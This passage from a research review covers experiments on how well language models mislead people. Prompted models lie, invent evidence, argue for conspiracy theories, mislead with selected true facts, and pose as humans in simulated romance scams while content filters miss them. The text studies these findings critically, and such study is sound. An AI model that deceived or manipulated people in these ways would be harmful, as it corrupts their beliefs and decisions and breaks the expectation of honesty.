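| Followed a persuader who argued for the wrong answer | – | 35.4% | 45.7% |
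| Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right one | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong one | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was more persuasive than human persuaders when arguing for both right and wrong answers, and its lead was larger for wrong ones. The 45.7% figure overstates how many people Claude misled, because people working alone also got about 30% of the answers wrong. The change in accuracy is a better measure. Claude's deceptive arguments lowered accuracy by 15 points, compared with 8 points for those of human persuaders.

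Both Claude and human persuaders were more effective when arguing for right answers, if their effects are measured as a share of the largest possible change in accuracy. Raw point changes can obscure this advantage because people working alone already scored 70%, so a persuader could raise accuracy by at most 30 points but lower it by up to 70. Claude raised accuracy by 12 points when it argued for right answers, about 41% of the possible gain, and caused 22% of the possible loss when it argued for wrong ones. For human persuaders, the figures were 26% and 11%.

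When the researchers removed 12 questions that almost everyone could answer alone, Claude still led human persuaders by about 10 points when arguing for wrong answers. Its lead when arguing for right answers shrank to 2.7 points, which could be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues then tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, with 374 new quiz takers, and had 185 others work alone. They replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. This follow-up had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with those from the first study, using only the kinds of question that both studies included. Quiz takers followed DeepSeek to the wrong answer 34.7% of the time and human persuaders 28.2% of the time. When arguing for right answers, DeepSeek led by about 2 points, which could be due to chance.

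Claude's figure for wrong answers on the same kinds of question was 40.0%, but the difference between the two models could also be due to chance. The comparison between DeepSeek and people is weaker evidence than the one with Claude because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the two studies.

### Confident words and a shrinking lead

The transcripts suggest some reasons for Claude's success. One question asked whether Darwin's ship was called the *Beagle*. A human persuader arguing for the wrong answer said that Darwin had sailed on the *Terrier*, which the builder had named after a favourite breed of dog. Claude, arguing for the same wrong answer, named the *Endeavour*, a real ship, and explained away any memory the listener might have of the *Beagle* by claiming that people confuse the two because Darwin wrote about beagles.

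Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for human persuaders. It also used more words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "totally", and Liu and colleagues propose that this expressed conviction helped it persuade. In their statistical model, such words accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's roughly 8-point lead. Length accounted for an estimated 4.8 points, but that estimate was much less certain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 10.9.

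Conviction is at most a small part of the explanation. DeepSeek used words expressing conviction even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall, and emphatic language did not explain AI's lead in the contests with debaters. The quiz did not vary wording at random, so the apparent effect of these words may have come from some other feature of Claude's writing that accompanied them.

Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each further question, while their results stayed level. Nearly all of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident of a right answer that Claude disputed, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Similar experiences with human persuaders did not have this effect.

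This suggests that people who catch a model arguing for something false become warier of it. The finding provides less evidence about people who do not know enough to catch it.

### An adviser that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question described a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and asked when the jar is half full. The answer is day 9, but many people are tempted to say day 5.

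Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to defend an assigned answer and allowed to lie. Over the first four conversations, the adviser established a track record of being always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

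The table gives the share of participants who adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation:

| The model's record | Participant had been unsure | Participant had been right and confident |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, with feedback | 95% | 67% |
| Always wrong, with feedback | 61% | 21% |
| Always right, no feedback | 90% | 38% |
| Always wrong, no feedback | 89% | 48% |

The column for unsure participants comes from two experiments with students. The model's final answer in those experiments was right about half the time, so students who adopted it were often correct. The other column comes from 203 students in a later experiment, which assigned feedback at random. These students had answered the final question correctly with an average confidence of 95%, and the model always argued for the wrong answer.

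People who got feedback relied much less on a model that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference. The consistently wrong model talked 48% of confident participants out of a correct answer, compared with 38% for the consistently right model, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimate that only about 3% would have switched by chance.

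Feedback did not fully protect people who were unsure, who still adopted the consistently wrong model's answer 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance. Feedback can also help a model mislead people if it has previously confirmed that the model was right. Of the confident participants who had seen the model proved right four times, 67% then gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had received the same good advice without confirmation.

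People without feedback still noticed some false claims. In the experiment that gave no feedback and used questions participants were unsure about, the consistently wrong model won 53% of its disagreements during the first four conversations, and the consistently right one won 83%. Yet participants trusted both equally in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people can be confident enough to keep their own answer but not enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

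This seems to conflict with the quiz, in which people grew warier of Claude even though they didn't learn the correct answers until the end. The questions may explain the difference. Someone who knows that Canberra is Australia's capital can be sure that a persuader who denies it is wrong, but someone with only a hunch about a physics puzzle may suspect that the adviser knows better. Unlike the students, the quiz takers could also earn money for accuracy.

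Even participants who received feedback could not tell why the model was wrong. Those who had used the consistently wrong version rated it about equally likely to have made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and to have followed instructions to mislead them (5.9). A user who discovers that a chatbot was wrong may therefore mistake deliberate deception for an ordinary error.

Being right helped the model mainly when it disagreed with people who were already confident. Across all four experiments, in the conversations where the model's record could not affect the comparison, it won 81% of disagreements when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. The researchers estimate that this gap was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their original answer and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Participants were at least 90% confident in only about a fifth of their answers,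 and 45% of those answers were wrong.

When the model gave only its answer, right answers were no more persuasive than wrong ones. Conversation may help expose a bad argument, but it also made the model far more persuasive. In the experiment with confident students, conversations persuaded 42% to accept a wrong answer, while a one-line hint persuaded 17%.

### AI advisers against human advisers

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. Participants discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, who had already answered them and now had to defend an assigned answer. Advisers had been right in either all four earlier conversations or two of them, and everyone received feedback.

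Across all five conversations, people ended up choosing the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. Most of the advice was correct, and the figures include conversations in which adviser and participant agreed from the start. They therefore measure how often people relied on their advisers, which was often sensible, rather than how often the advisers misled them.

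The fifth conversation is more informative about deception, because the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was equally likely to be assigned the right or the wrong answer:

| The adviser argued for | AI adviser succeeded | Human adviser succeeded | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 78% | 65% | 13 points |
| The wrong answer | 63% | 33% | 30 points |

The truth advantage was 15 points for AI and 32 for people, though this difference could be due to chance. As in the quiz with Claude, AI's lead over people was larger when it argued for something false.

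People may be worse at defending answers they do not believe. Human advisers succeeded 43% of the time when defending a wrong answer they had chosen themselves, but only 26% when they had originally chosen the right one. They also openly abandoned their assigned answer in 6.4% of conversations, while GPT-5 did so in none of its 702. The older GPT-4.5 sometimes gave in, especially on the sourdough question, where it conceded in 54% of the conversations in which it had to defend day 5. Reluctance or inability to defend falsehoods provides some protection against human persuaders, and the change from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 suggests that the same protection against AI persuaders can weaken as models get better at following instructions.

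Neither study tested people skilled at deception. The human persuaders were untrained members of the public, and a practised fraudster might do much better. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as the humans' messages. The models tested are now more than a year old.

### A week of friendly messages

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested a slower form of deception, the romance-baiting scam, in which criminals befriend someone by text over weeks or months and then steer them towards a fake investment. The researchers simulated the friendship stage on WhatsApp for seven days. They told participants to expect chats with two people, but one was an AI system that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write its messages. The system made small typing errors, paused before replying, went offline at night and had instructions to deny being an AI.

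On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Participants agreed to 46% of the requests from AI partners and 18% of those from human partners. They also reported more trust in the AI and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. One participant described the AI as "a very good listener".

Only 22 people completed the study, so the difference in compliance is about ten people against four. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and some participants may just have preferred one kind. The result on trust is firmer, because each participant rated both partners and the difference was too large to explain easily by chance.

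The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and that many work under threat. The experiment included no human scammers, and nobody asked participants for money, so the headline of WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) overstates the findings.

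The AI lied mainly about what it was, but the conversations were mostly ordinary friendly chat. Three widely used content filters detected none of the romance-baiting conversations the researchers gave them. As with half-truths, checking each message separately can miss the purpose of the whole conversation.

A much larger set of experiments may support the finding that AI is good at gaining trust, but the details are not public. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had studied 16,000 people in games that gave them an incentive to keep information from an AI partner. Gausen called AI systems "superhuman" at extracting the secrets but gave no figures. Getting someone to reveal a secret is also a different skill from getting them to believe something false.

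### Lies and half-truths in the transcripts

Jones and colleagues also examined how their advisers misled people. They used a language model to label 3,563 conversations from the four experiments for false statements and, separately, for misleading content, such as an important omission or a true fact that pointed towards the wrong answer.

| Conversations containing | AI advisers | Human advisers |
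|---|---|---|
| A false statement | 51% | 49% |
| A misleading statement | 37% | 25% |

AI and human advisers had similar figures for false statements, but AI advisers had to defend a wrong answer in about half of their conversations and human advisers in only about a quarter. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 and people had the same task. When defending a wrong answer, GPT-5 made false statements in 96% of conversations and people in 88%. When defending a right answer, GPT-5 made them in only 5% and people in 35%. One person supported a true claim by writing that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall".

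The adviser made misleading statements but no false ones in only 51 of the 3,563 conversations (1.4%). The experiments are therefore evidence that AI can lie more persuasively than untrained people, but they don't show whether it is also better at misleading people with true facts.

The 1.4% does not show that half-truths are rare elsewhere, because these advisers had little reason to use them. The researchers had allowed GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 to lie, and nobody would check the claims or punish a false one. The format also made lying hard to avoid. The car seller in the earlier example could dodge the question, but an adviser who has to convince someone that the jar is half full on day 5 will almost certainly say so. A company that could be sued for false advertising has much more reason to keep to true statements.

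The model was more likely to succeed in conversations that contained misleading statements, even after the researchers controlled for the participant's confidence and whether the model's answer was true. But nearly all of those conversations also contained false statements, so this result can't show how well misleading statements work without false ones.

The count is also uncertain. When two of the researchers independently labelled 140 conversations, their agreement about misleading statements was only 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. This was the lowest figure for any category, compared with 0.76 for false statements. All 140 conversations came from the experiment with confident students, so the check did not cover human advisers or GPT-5. Some conversations counted as honest may contain half-truths that the labelling missed.

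## Lies, half-truths and truth in conversations about conspiracy theories

The advisers in the reasoning experiments were free to lie, and they almost never misled anyone with true statements alone. To measure how much half-truths can mislead people, researchers need to compare a model that is allowed to lie with one that isn't. Thomas Costello and seven colleagues did this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They released the paper in January 2026 with three studies and added a fourth in July 2026. In all, 3,996 American adults discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued either for it or against it.

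### How the conversations worked

Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave their reasons for believing and doubting it. A language model checked that they sounded uncertain, and an AI tool condensed the theory into one sentence. Participants then rated their confidence that the sentence was true, from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued.

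Because the participants were uncertain about the theories, the researchers could assign each of them at random to a model arguing for a theory or against it, which made the two groups comparable. If a model had argued for the theories with sceptics and against them with believers, any difference in the results could have come from differences between sceptics and believers. But the results don't cover people who firmly believe or reject a theory.

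Each chat opened with the participant's own description. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. They could send up to ten messages and sent four or five on average. Afterwards they rated the sentence again.

In Studies 1, 2 and 4, the system prompt told the model to argue as a confident expert, to build the most compelling case it could and to invent evidence if that helped. The prompts for arguing for and against a conspiracy theory differed only in direction, so the model was free to make things up in both cases. In Study 3, the researchers removed the permission to invent evidence and required accurate and truthful arguments.

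| Study | Model and instruction | Belief change, arguing for the theory | Belief change, arguing against it | Accuracy of claims, arguing for | Accuracy of claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with safeguards removed, free to invent | +13.6 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o, free to invent | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 90 | 91 |

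The belief changes for Studies 1 and 3 come from the July revision, which moved those estimates by less than a quarter of a point. The other figures come from the January version. A model with web access rated the accuracy of about 40 claims per conversation, or more than 95,000 across the three studies, on a scale from 0 to 100.

### When the model could lie

Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had trained to stop refusing harmful requests. This version argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was told to, and belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on average.

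One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model endorsed the theory at once, citing supposed classified documents and laboratory findings of barium and aluminium in the air. It then raised health risks and the lack of public consent, and sympathised with the participant's growing alarm. The participant's confidence in the theory rose from 49 to 99.

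Few participants moved that far, but the average effect appeared for more than one kind of theory. Among the 101 people who discussed COVID-19, belief rose by about 20 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by about 17 when it argued against it. Among the 178 who discussed the assassination of President Kennedy, belief changed by about 14 points in each direction. Theories about rigged US elections may be an exception. The model raised belief in them by 13.6 points but lowered it by only 5.6, and with 56 people in that group, the smaller change could be due to chance. The conversations also shifted participants' belief in conspiracy theories they had not discussed.

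Study 2 repeated the experiment with the standard GPT-4o that OpenAI offered to developers. Despite its safeguards, this model argued for conspiracy theories as readily as the altered version and was about as persuasive.

Claims were less accurate in conversations supporting the conspiracy theory than in those opposing it, though most were still true. In Study 1, about 20% of the claims in supporting conversations scored below 40, compared with 10% in opposing conversations. Some people therefore evidently reached a more accurate view with the help of false claims. If we counted only changed minds, these cases would look like successes for truth.

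### When the model had to be accurate

The truth constraint in Study 3 raised the accuracy of the model's claims to about 90, whether it argued for or against the conspiracy theory. Arguing against the theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, close to the earlier results, but arguing for it raised belief by only 4.6 points.

Some of the effect was lost because the model sometimes changed sides. In the January analysis, it failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it had been told to. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these and found that the model often began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it presented accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in the conversations where it failed, about as much as if the model had been told to oppose the theory from the start.

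The model raised belief by an estimated 8 points when it stayed on its assigned side. The overall rise in the January version was 4.8 points, so if 15% of conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points, the other 85% must have raised it by about 8.2 points (0.85 × 8.2 − 0.15 × 14.4 = 4.8). Standard GPT-4o had raised belief by 11.9 points when it could lie, so the truthful case for a conspiracy theory was roughly two-thirds as persuasive. About half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.8 points came from the model changing sides, and half from weaker persuasion when it did not.

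The January text reports that the effect fell by 67% in these conversations. This seems inconsistent with its other numbers, which imply that about 67% of the effect remained.

The estimate of 8 points may also overstate how persuasive half-truths are. It was probably easiest for the model to stay on its assigned side when a theory had many suggestive facts in its favour, and a truthful case should work best for those theories. The researchers allowed for this by comparing these conversations with ones in which the model argued against theories it would also have argued for. The truthful case for a theory was still 3.2 points weaker than the case against one, but the 95% interval ran from 0.2 to 6.1, so the gap could be very small.

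The comparison between Study 2 and Study 3 is also uncertain because the researchers did not randomly assign people between them. Participants in Study 3 were about 48 years old on average, compared with 59 in the earlier studies. If younger people were simply harder to persuade, however, the opposing arguments should also have lost strength, and they lost little. According to the July revision, the team did not preregister Study 3 separately. The researchers reused the design of the preregistered Study 2 and chose the new instruction before collecting data, but they now label all of Study 3's results exploratory.

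### True parts and a false whole

The July revision distinguishes local truth, the accuracy of each claim, from global truth, the accuracy of the picture that the claims add up to. The distinction is meant to explain how a model limited to accurate claims could still promote a conspiracy theory.

A persuader promoting the theory that aircraft secretly spray chemicals could truthfully say that the US Army released a fluorescent powder over American cities during the Cold War, without residents' knowledge, to study how a chemical attack might spread. The persuader could add, also truthfully, that scientists have since proposed spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. A fact-checker who scored these statements one by one would find nothing to correct. Someone who heard only these statements might still conclude that the trails behind passenger jets are part of a secret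 programme, even though none of the statements supports that conclusion.

The instruction in Study 3 applied to individual claims. It affected the overall argument only indirectly, because for most conspiracy theories, most of the accurate facts count against the theory. In the earlier example with a hundred facts, about thirty favoured the false claim. A speaker can fill a short message from those thirty, but a model that keeps answering a doubtful listener's questions will eventually need some of the other seventy. This may be why GPT-4o drifted towards the opposing side.

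This protection would be weaker for a false claim that many facts seem to support. It also depended on GPT-4o being easily diverted from its task. In the reasoning experiments, GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned its assigned answer, while the newer GPT-5 never did. A model as consistent as GPT-5 might keep to the misleading facts throughout, and its effect could then be closer to the 8 points than to the 4.6.

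Costello and colleagues conclude that the constrained model appeared to be paltering. The model also did not need to fill a conversation with falsehoods to persuade people. In all three studies, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief substantially, by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points.

The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers scored the accuracy of claims but did not count half-truths or vary them separately. An average of 90 allows for some false claims, which may have produced part of the 4.6 points. The January scores also cover everything the model asserted, so when it drifted into opposing the theory, its accurate objections raised the average. The July revision scores only checkable claims that support the assigned side.

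Some of the theories may be true. One common topic was whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about. A person who became somewhat more confident that it did after hearing accurate evidence has not necessarily been misled. The paper treats conspiracy theories as a stand-in for claims that the evidence makes unlikely, which is reasonable on average but not for every conversation.

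Despite these doubts, Study 3 is the best evidence so far that a language model can move people towards unlikely beliefs while staying mostly within the facts. It is also evidence that the model is a good deal less effective at promoting such beliefs when it isn't allowed to lie.

One added instruction removed most of the lies seen in Study 2, so they were not due only to a lack of better information. GPT-4o could tell many of its false claims from its true ones, and it used the false ones when the prompt allowed it.

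### Newer models and a refusal

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the July revision added a study of four more recent models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4. The researchers randomly assigned each of 1,272 participants a model and a side, and kept each developer's default safeguards. As in Studies 1 and 2, the prompt allowed the models to invent evidence. The models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, roughly twice as many as GPT-4o had.

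GPT-5.2 stood out because it largely refused to argue for conspiracy theories, and belief in them fell by about 14 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. A refusal alone would probably not have changed their beliefs, so the fall suggests that the model also explained what was wrong with the theory and that participants listened. The researchers scored refusals and attempts to persuade separately because a model can decline a request and still argue for the opposite conclusion.

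Developers can change how willing a model is to promote conspiracy theories. OpenAI made both GPT-4o, whose safeguards did not stop it from promoting them at all, and GPT-5.2, which was less willing to do so. According to Costello and colleagues, the chance that an AI deceives someone is the chance that it acts deceptively (propensity) times the chance that it succeeds when it does (efficacy). GPT-5.2's safeguards reduced its propensity. The truth constraint in Study 3 reduced both propensity and efficacy, because GPT-4o argued for the theory less often and less persuasively.

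However, GPT-5.2 was refusing an unusually blatant request, which asked for the strongest possible case for a conspiracy theory and permitted fabricated evidence. Study 4 did not test what the newer models do when an operator asks for an accurate but one-sided case, which is closer to how a company with lawyers would word such a request.

### Correcting the false beliefs

Everyone who had heard a model argue for a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving. They first read a notice that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the persuader's secret instructions, and was told to rebut each false claim.

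Belief in the theory fell by 17.7 points in Study 1 and by 14.6 points in Study 2, in both cases to below its level before the experiment. The beliefs the model had induced could therefore be reversed, at least within the same hour.

The conditions for correcting people were close to ideal, because the correction came within minutes, reached everyone and addressed exactly what each person had heard. Few people misled by a chatbot at home would get such a correction. Participants also knew by then that the researchers considered the earlier claims false, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

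The procedure was also better suited to correcting lies than half-truths. A corrector can show that a classified document does not exist. But if the document exists and the first model left out what is on the next page, the corrector has no false claim to rebut and has to supply the missing context.

### Whether truth has an advantage

True claims might be more persuasive than false ones, since they usually have more and better evidence behind them and people respond to strong arguments. But a liar could be more persuasive by inventing whatever evidence would be most convincing.

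Average belief in Studies 1 and 2 supports neither expectation. The model was slightly more persuasive when arguing for the conspiracy theory in Study 1 and when arguing against it in Study 2. Both differences could be due to chance. Judging by the width of the January intervals, a truth advantage of more than about 4 points would be hard to reconcile with either result.

That calculation assumes that people's beliefs would not have changed without persuasion, and none of the four studies had a control group to check this. Random assignment makes the total gap between the two sides trustworthy, about 26 points in Study 1. It is less certain how much of that gap came from belief rising on one side and how much from it falling on the other. If thinking about a theory for a few minutes made people 2 points more inclined to believe it, the model's real effects in Study 1 would have been 11.6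 points upwards and 14.1 downwards, giving truth a small advantage.

The two groups also differed in how far individuals moved, which the averages don't show. In Study 1, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory shifted by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for it. Small shifts were more common among those who heard arguments for their theory. Costello and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model persuaded many people that a theory might have something to it, and persuaded a smaller number to give one up almost entirely.

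Part of this could come from where people started on the scale. Someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40, and people in the opposing condition began at about 55 on average, which left them slightly more room to fall. The researchers also noticed the pattern only after looking at the data, so it is worth following up but is weaker evidence than a preregistered result would be.

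Study 4 found a stronger asymmetry in what people said they would post online. Participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share each one. Five language models scored how far each post supported the theory, from 0 to 100. The researchers subtracted 50 from that score and multiplied the result by the likelihood of sharing. For example, a post that scores 80 and has a 40% chance of being shared counts as 30 × 0.4 = 12, while one that scores 20 with the same chance counts as −12.

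Arguments against the theories changed what people would say in public much more than arguments for them did. A likely reason is that people who privately find a conspiracy theory more plausible may still not want friends to see them endorse it, whereas expressing doubt carries little risk to their reputation. If so, a falsehood from a chatbot may spread less from person to person than a correction would. However, participants didn't actually post anything, and the preregistered comparison averaged all four models, so GPT-5.2's refusals probably widened the gap.

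Other findings favour the model that argued for the conspiracy theory. In Study 1, people's trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after a model had argued for their theory, and by 0.37 after it had argued against it. They also rated the supporting model's arguments as stronger, its information as newer and its manner as more collaborative. They rated the two models as about equally unbiased. Study 2 produced a similar pattern. Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the supporting model was taking their side. The ratings need some caution, because a passage in the paper's July revision that pools them across studies appears to conflict with Studies 1 and 2 and with the abstract.

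In each of the first three studies, people who were inclined to believe conspiracy theories in general also responded less to arguments against a conspiracy theory, relative to arguments for it. Any advantage that truth has in persuading people may therefore be smallest among those most likely to believe false conspiracy theories.

The clearest truth advantage in the paper is the 6.4-point gap in Study 3, which appeared only after the researchers barred the model from inventing evidence. Listeners who heard both sides argued without that restriction showed little preference for the true one. This fits the reasoning experiments, in which Jones and colleagues found a weaker truth advantage for AI than for people, and only among participants who were already confident, a group the conspiracy studies had excluded.

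### People and models with the same facts

None of the four conspiracy studies included human persuaders, so they don't show that AI misleads people better than humans can. The 13.6-point rise is large, but a practised conspiracy theorist given the same five minutes might have produced a larger or smaller one.

For half-truths, no published experiment appears to have given people and language models the same true facts, forbidden both to lie and measured who left the more misleading impression. Some studies have done parts of this. Walter gave a model and human persuaders the same list of arguments about immigration, but asked them to reduce polarisation, not to mislead. JANUS supplied a fixed set of facts and measured the slant, but had no human writers and did not measure what readers came to believe.

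The drug example from the beginning could serve as a test. People and models would be given the same ten accurate facts about the drug, including both risk figures, and asked to make it seem harmless without stating anything false. Readers would then estimate how many users in 10,000 have the side effect because of the drug. The correct answer is two, so researchers could measure how far each persuader had misled them. A second version could let the model use everything it has learned, and a third could limit it to human writing speed and length. Comparing the three would separate skill at choosing and wording facts from the advantages of knowing more and writing faster.

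Existing results give little basis for predicting whether people or AI systems would be better at misleading with half-truths. In the land negotiation, the buyers' half-truth misled sellers almost as well as a lie did. GPT-4o's mostly accurate case for a conspiracy theory was between about 40% and 70% as effective as a case that could include lies, depending on whether one counts the conversations in which it argued against the theory instead. This difference doesn't show that people are better at misleading with half-truths, because the tasks were so different. The buyer had to hide one fact that the seller had no other way to learn, while GPT-4o had to build support for an entire story that participants already had reasons to doubt.

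## How far the laboratory results carry into ordinary life

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers paid people to have a conversation and measured their beliefs within minutes of it. For AI persuasion to do much harm outside the laboratory, its effects have to last until people act on them, and it has to reach people who aren't being paid to listen.

### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in their contests between AI and human persuaders. Of the 4,055 people who had discussed British policy issues, 2,782 rated their agreement again, a median of ten months after the conversation.

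| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect at the follow-up | 95% interval at the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

AI was still ahead, but only by 1.5 points. It had kept about 14% of its original effect, and the human persuaders about 5%. Those shares are too uncertain to show that AI's effects fade more slowly. Judging by the intervals in the table, AI could have kept 3% to 26%, and the human persuaders 0% to 26%. The team did not preregister the follow-up, but people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human.

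The small remaining effect suggests that participants had not only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since they probably would not have kept that up for ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that AI's effect faded faster than the human one. They had thought it might, because AI's long, rapid messages left people little time to think of objections.

Other studies followed people for shorter periods and found that more of the effect remained. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the 2-to-3-point shift in the *Nature* election experiments remained after a month. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, a change still present two months later. How much of the effect remains may depend on the subject as well as the time elapsed. People keep hearing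 arguments about pensions and immigration in the news, while someone who has dropped a conspiracy theory may seldom hear the case for it again.

Researchers have a duty to correct false beliefs that a model has caused, as they did in the 2026 experiments on conspiracy theories, which makes it harder to find out how long such beliefs last. Even if a false belief fades, that offers little protection to people who act on it quickly. A more accurate belief ten months later may not help a voter who was misled on the eve of an election, or a patient who stopped taking a medicine the evening they were misled.

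### From opinions to signatures

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults that tested whether AI could change what people do. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Some participants then talked for about seven minutes with a language model instructed to get them to sign without revealing this aim. A control group talked to a model about something neutral, such as recycling.

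Participants who said yes were counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and pressed a button. They could give up at any point.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (March 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, reports that about 21% signed without persuasion and about 40% signed with it, which fits the second experiment. The two experiments used different models, different instructions and some different petitions, so the larger effect in 2026 does not necessarily mean that models had improved.

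Other actions changed less. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation about 8 pence more from a bonus they had earned. They also clicked slightly more often in a dull task that raised money for it, but this effect was no longer clear when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few points, neither result rules out a moderate relationship. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and a wider one for the second. The eight strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which left less variation for changes in opinion to predict.

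Better evidence of a difference comes from the prompt to provide facts about the issue. Among the eight strategies, it was the most effective at changing opinions and the least effective at getting signatures:

| What the model had instructions to do | Rise in signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Choose freely among all the other strategies | 23.7 |
| Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
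| Lead the person from shared values to a firm pledge | 20.6 |
| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The earlier finding that persuasion rises with the number of claims may therefore apply to opinions but not to actions. In an exploratory analysis, the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but produced signatures mainly among people who did. A possible reason is that supporters didn't need many more facts and only had to be prompted to sign.

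These experiments show that AI can affect what people do without changing their opinions much. They don't measure how well AI misleads, because someone who signs a petition they already agreed with has not necessarily acquired a false belief. Some of the methods, such as leading people step by step towards a pledge, also fit the earlier accounts of manipulation better than they fit distortion.

Signing took fairly little effort, and the website was one click away. The researchers say future work should test decisions with higher stakes, such as vaccination.

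### What short trials leave out

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that most research defines persuasion too narrowly, as a short-term change of attitude between two surveys. They also count as persuasion changes in behaviour and slower effects, such as a lasting change in belief or in where someone looks for information. For example, a person could start going to a chatbot first for health advice without changing any opinion that researchers measured in a survey.

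Wardle and colleagues' other main complaint is that researchers treat the model as a uniform stimulus, like a pill, when the same reply may strike one person as expert advice and another as a company's script. They support this with an analysis of transcripts from the 2024 experiment on reducing belief in conspiracy theories, in which some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive or gullible. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker."

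That research concerns AI meant to correct false beliefs, so it bears only indirectly on AI that misleads. But the point about how listeners see the source applies to any generalisation from a laboratory. Paid participants have some reason to assume that a chatbot in a university study is respectable. People have less trust in a stranger's text message before an election, and may have more in an assistant they have relied on for two years. The laboratory figure could therefore be too high for the text message and too low for the assistant.

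Wardle and colleagues accept that randomised trials are good at establishing cause and effect, but want other methods used alongside them. Trials can also address part of their criticism. The petition study was a randomised trial, and measuring an action as well as an attitude led to different conclusions than measuring the attitude alone would have.

### Getting people to listen

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Participants sign up to listen, and they treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default. Their willingness to take part also suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly.

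The American midterm elections of 2026 gave some idea of how hard it is to draw people into long conversations with a chatbot. A few campaigns used chatbots to text with voters. Tadepalli cites one in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and only 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

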